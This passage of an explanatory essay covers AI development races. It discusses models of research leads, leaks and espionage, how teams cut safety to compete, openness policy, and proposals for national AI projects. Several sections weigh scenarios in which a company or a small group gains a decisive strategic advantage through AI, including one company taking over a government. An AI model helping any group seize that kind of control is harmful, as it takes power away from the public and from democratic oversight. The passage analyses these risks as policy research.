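A fixed lead in ideas also amounts to less time as research speeds up. A leader that is 300 ideas ahead of a rival gaining 100 a year has a three-year lead. If the rival starts gaining 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

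Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches each point three seconds after the first. This is what happens if every project hoards all its ideas. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from publications, however, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The front car gains a little distance, but the time between them becomes much shorter.

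Kokotajlo decided that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a decisive strategic advantage was possible. He thought a single corporation would probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a smaller group, such as a company, could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones, and imagined a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it.

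### If research speeds up, do leaks?

They never settled whether leaks would speed up along with research. The formula for the lead shows how much depends on this. The table below applies it to the battery firm whose employee sold the drawings after 10 months, supposing that everyone's research now goes ten times faster. Times are in months, and the last column converts the lead into months of research at the old speed.

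| What becomes ten times faster | Independent invention | Leak time | Build time | Lead | Lead at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 10 | 14 | 24 | 24 |
| Research, leaks and building | 3.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Research only | 3.6 | 10 | 14 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Research and building, with a spy already in place | 3.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 14 |

If everything speeds up equally, the firm's lead is shorter in months, but the firm gets the same amount of research done in it. If leaks and building stay slow, as Kokotajlo's argument requires, the firm gets 50% more research done during its lead than before. The employee's theft no longer matters, because the rival reinvents the battery before the stolen drawings arrive. But independent invention, which security can't prevent, still ends the lead in under four months.

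The spy in the last row is a serious problem for Kokotajlo's claim, because he assumed that the rate of successful spying would rise only a little. A spy with permanent access to a firm's files gets whatever its researchers write, so if they write ten times as much, the spy steals ten times as much with no extra effort. AI companies may already have such spies. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major developers say things like "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already" (the Chinese Communist Party). This is a second-hand report of a suspicion, but the people who suspect it are responsible for keeping spies out.

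Build time may not shrink as much as research time. A thief can copy model weights in hours, but a country that needs new data centres or factories can't build them ten times faster just because its scientists are thinking faster. Even if Soviet physicists had worked ten times as fast after 1945, they would still have had to wait for the uranium.

### Why it can be dangerous to know a rival's progress

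Secrecy also affects how careful the competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than reductions in safety do.

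A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

With *n* teams, the winner's safety level depends on what the teams know:

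- If they don't know anybody's capability, including their own, it is µ ÷ (e × n).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it is the winner's capability ÷ (e × n − e + 1).
- If they all know everyone's capability, it is the winner's margin over the second-best team ÷ e.

In each case the safety level is 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk of disaster for two particular pairs of capabilities is:

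| What the teams know | 1.8 against 1.7 | 1.8 against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 10% | 10% |
| Both capabilities | 90% | 0% |

The 90% comes from each team undercutting the other on safety. If the leader took full precautions, it would score 0.8. The second team could then win with 0.81 by lowering its safety level to 0.89. The leader would have to respond by lowering its own, and this would continue until the second team had no precautions left and the leader's safety level was down to 0.1. When the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.5, the second team can't win even with no precautions, so the leader can take full precautions.

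With two teams, the average risk over every possible pair of capabilities is 0% if the teams know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%.

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but it isn't always highest when they know everybody's. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if they know both. Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust needed to reduce enmity.

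The model leaves out theft, but adding it shows that a leak can make a race more dangerous without changing who wins. Suppose a stolen design raises the second team's capability from 0.5 to 1.7, and both teams know it. The risk of disaster rises from 0% to 90%, even though the leader's own technology is unchanged.

### When a small advantage doesn't guarantee victory

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score wins even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. If one of two states has a score *d* points higher than the other, its chance of winning is:

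> 1 ÷ (1 + 2.718^(−m × d))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With an advantage of 0.1, the leading state has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99% chance if *m* is 50.

When *m* is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it has less reason to do so even against a close rival. Knowing both capabilities is then safer than knowing only one's own, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. When *m* is high, close rivals are more dangerous, and knowing both becomes riskier than knowing only one's own. In the plotted case, the switch comes at about *m* = 6. Knowing neither capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but no real government knows so little.

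They think *m* is low when nobody is sure how to build the technology and rises as the remaining steps become clear. If so, announcing progress may be fairly safe early in a project and more dangerous near the end.

They also found that a race is riskier if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then controls only part of the danger, so it benefits less from its own precautions. When nobody knows anything, enmity is at its maximum, and both states' precautions count equally, each state may take as little as half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered.

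Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers of ignorance with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". America hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Their example of secrecy preventing a race is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to do the same.

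Neither case is a good test of the model. The missile gap shows that a government will spend more if it overestimates its rival, but not that it will take fewer precautions. South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built a bomb even if they had known everything about South Africa's.

### What should developers publish?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers what would happen if developers published their code and research as they worked. If they all had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in data and computing power, so he expects developers to be closer together in the final stage of the race.

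He gives an example in which a developer needs six more months to make an otherwise finished AI safe. A developer with a year's lead can take the six months and still be first. One with a four-month lead, roughly the recent gap between closed and open-weight models, would have to give up its lead or skip the work. A lead also matters if the safe version is less capable. If it ran 100 times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead could use it without losing its lead.

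Openness also has the advantage of making it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, which Elon Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom agreed that openness has this effect but doubted that having many powerful AIs would keep any of them in check. If developers all built on the same published code, their AIs might share the same flaw.

It is also unclear whether openness would favour small developers or large ones. If developers have to discover everything for themselves, large ones have a big advantage. If most of the ideas are public, a small team might add the last one and win, unless computing power is the main obstacle, in which case rich companies and governments would still be ahead. In Kokotajlo's model, published ideas also help a competitor that publishes nothing.

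Bostrom's advice therefore depends on what a developer would be publishing:

| Information | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Safety methods and known risks | Publish, if this doesn't give away much else |
| Goals and who controls the project | Publish, because it builds trust |
| What the AI can do and what developers expect next | Mixed: it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Research and code | Useful in the near term, but risky as the race nears its end |

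If a developer publishes its research now but remains free to stop when the race gets close, nobody can rely on its promise to share the benefits, and that promise was one of the best reasons for openness. Its rivals would also notice when it stopped publishing, as Flerov noticed when American physics journals stopped publishing fission research.

### A closed national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a case for racing earlier that year in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and that China could compete for it unless American laboratories drastically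 improve their security. He adds that every month of lead also matters for safety, because the risks are greatest in a tight race. Bostrom worries about openness for a similar reason. If a government could stop leaks, its researchers would have more time to be careful.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and conclude that this makes racing for it self-defeating. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China will keep pace with the American project. If they can't, China may attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds, to avoid being at America's mercy. Better security could therefore make a war more likely.

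They see three ways out of this, none of them promising. China might not realise what is at stake, but then America would have no reason to race. America might hide its progress, but they think this unlikely because the data centres, electricity use and movements of researchers would be visible. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Extreme security might also put off talented staff, and concentrating the work at a few sites would make it easier to destroy.

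A secret project could also endanger democracy at home. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as over a foreign one, and secrecy would make it harder for the public or Congress to restrain them.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly predicted that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, starting with cyberattacks. They thought the threat of sabotage might deter such attempts, whereas Katzke and Futerman put more hope in an agreement.

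Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that believes the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even inspections that are far from perfect could provide that much confidence.

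This depends heavily on valuing a solo win at only 2, which reflects their belief that even the winner would probably suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure the other wouldn't race before holding back itself. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the other state did. Supporters of a national project presumably think winning is worth much more than 2, and inspections can't settle that disagreement.

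A rival may also misread a state's intentions. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that hedging that seems sensible to one side can look like aggression to the other. Kokotajlo once studied how a project could win by hoarding ideas, but he now favours openness between governments. In *AI 2040*, a plan he co-wrote that is discussed on a Lawfare podcast, America and China become extremely transparent about AI research to avoid a race. *The IAEA Solution* models another option, a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

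Any such agreement has to let inspectors check whether a forbidden project exists (the existence secret) without showing them how to build one (the design secret). This is often difficult, because an inspector checking for one weapon may learn about others. Katzke and Futerman think it would be easier for superintelligence, since satellites can already detect the enormous data centres that a project would need. They concede that it would become harder if developers could spread the training over many smaller sites or needed much less computing power. Better methods are already reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability.
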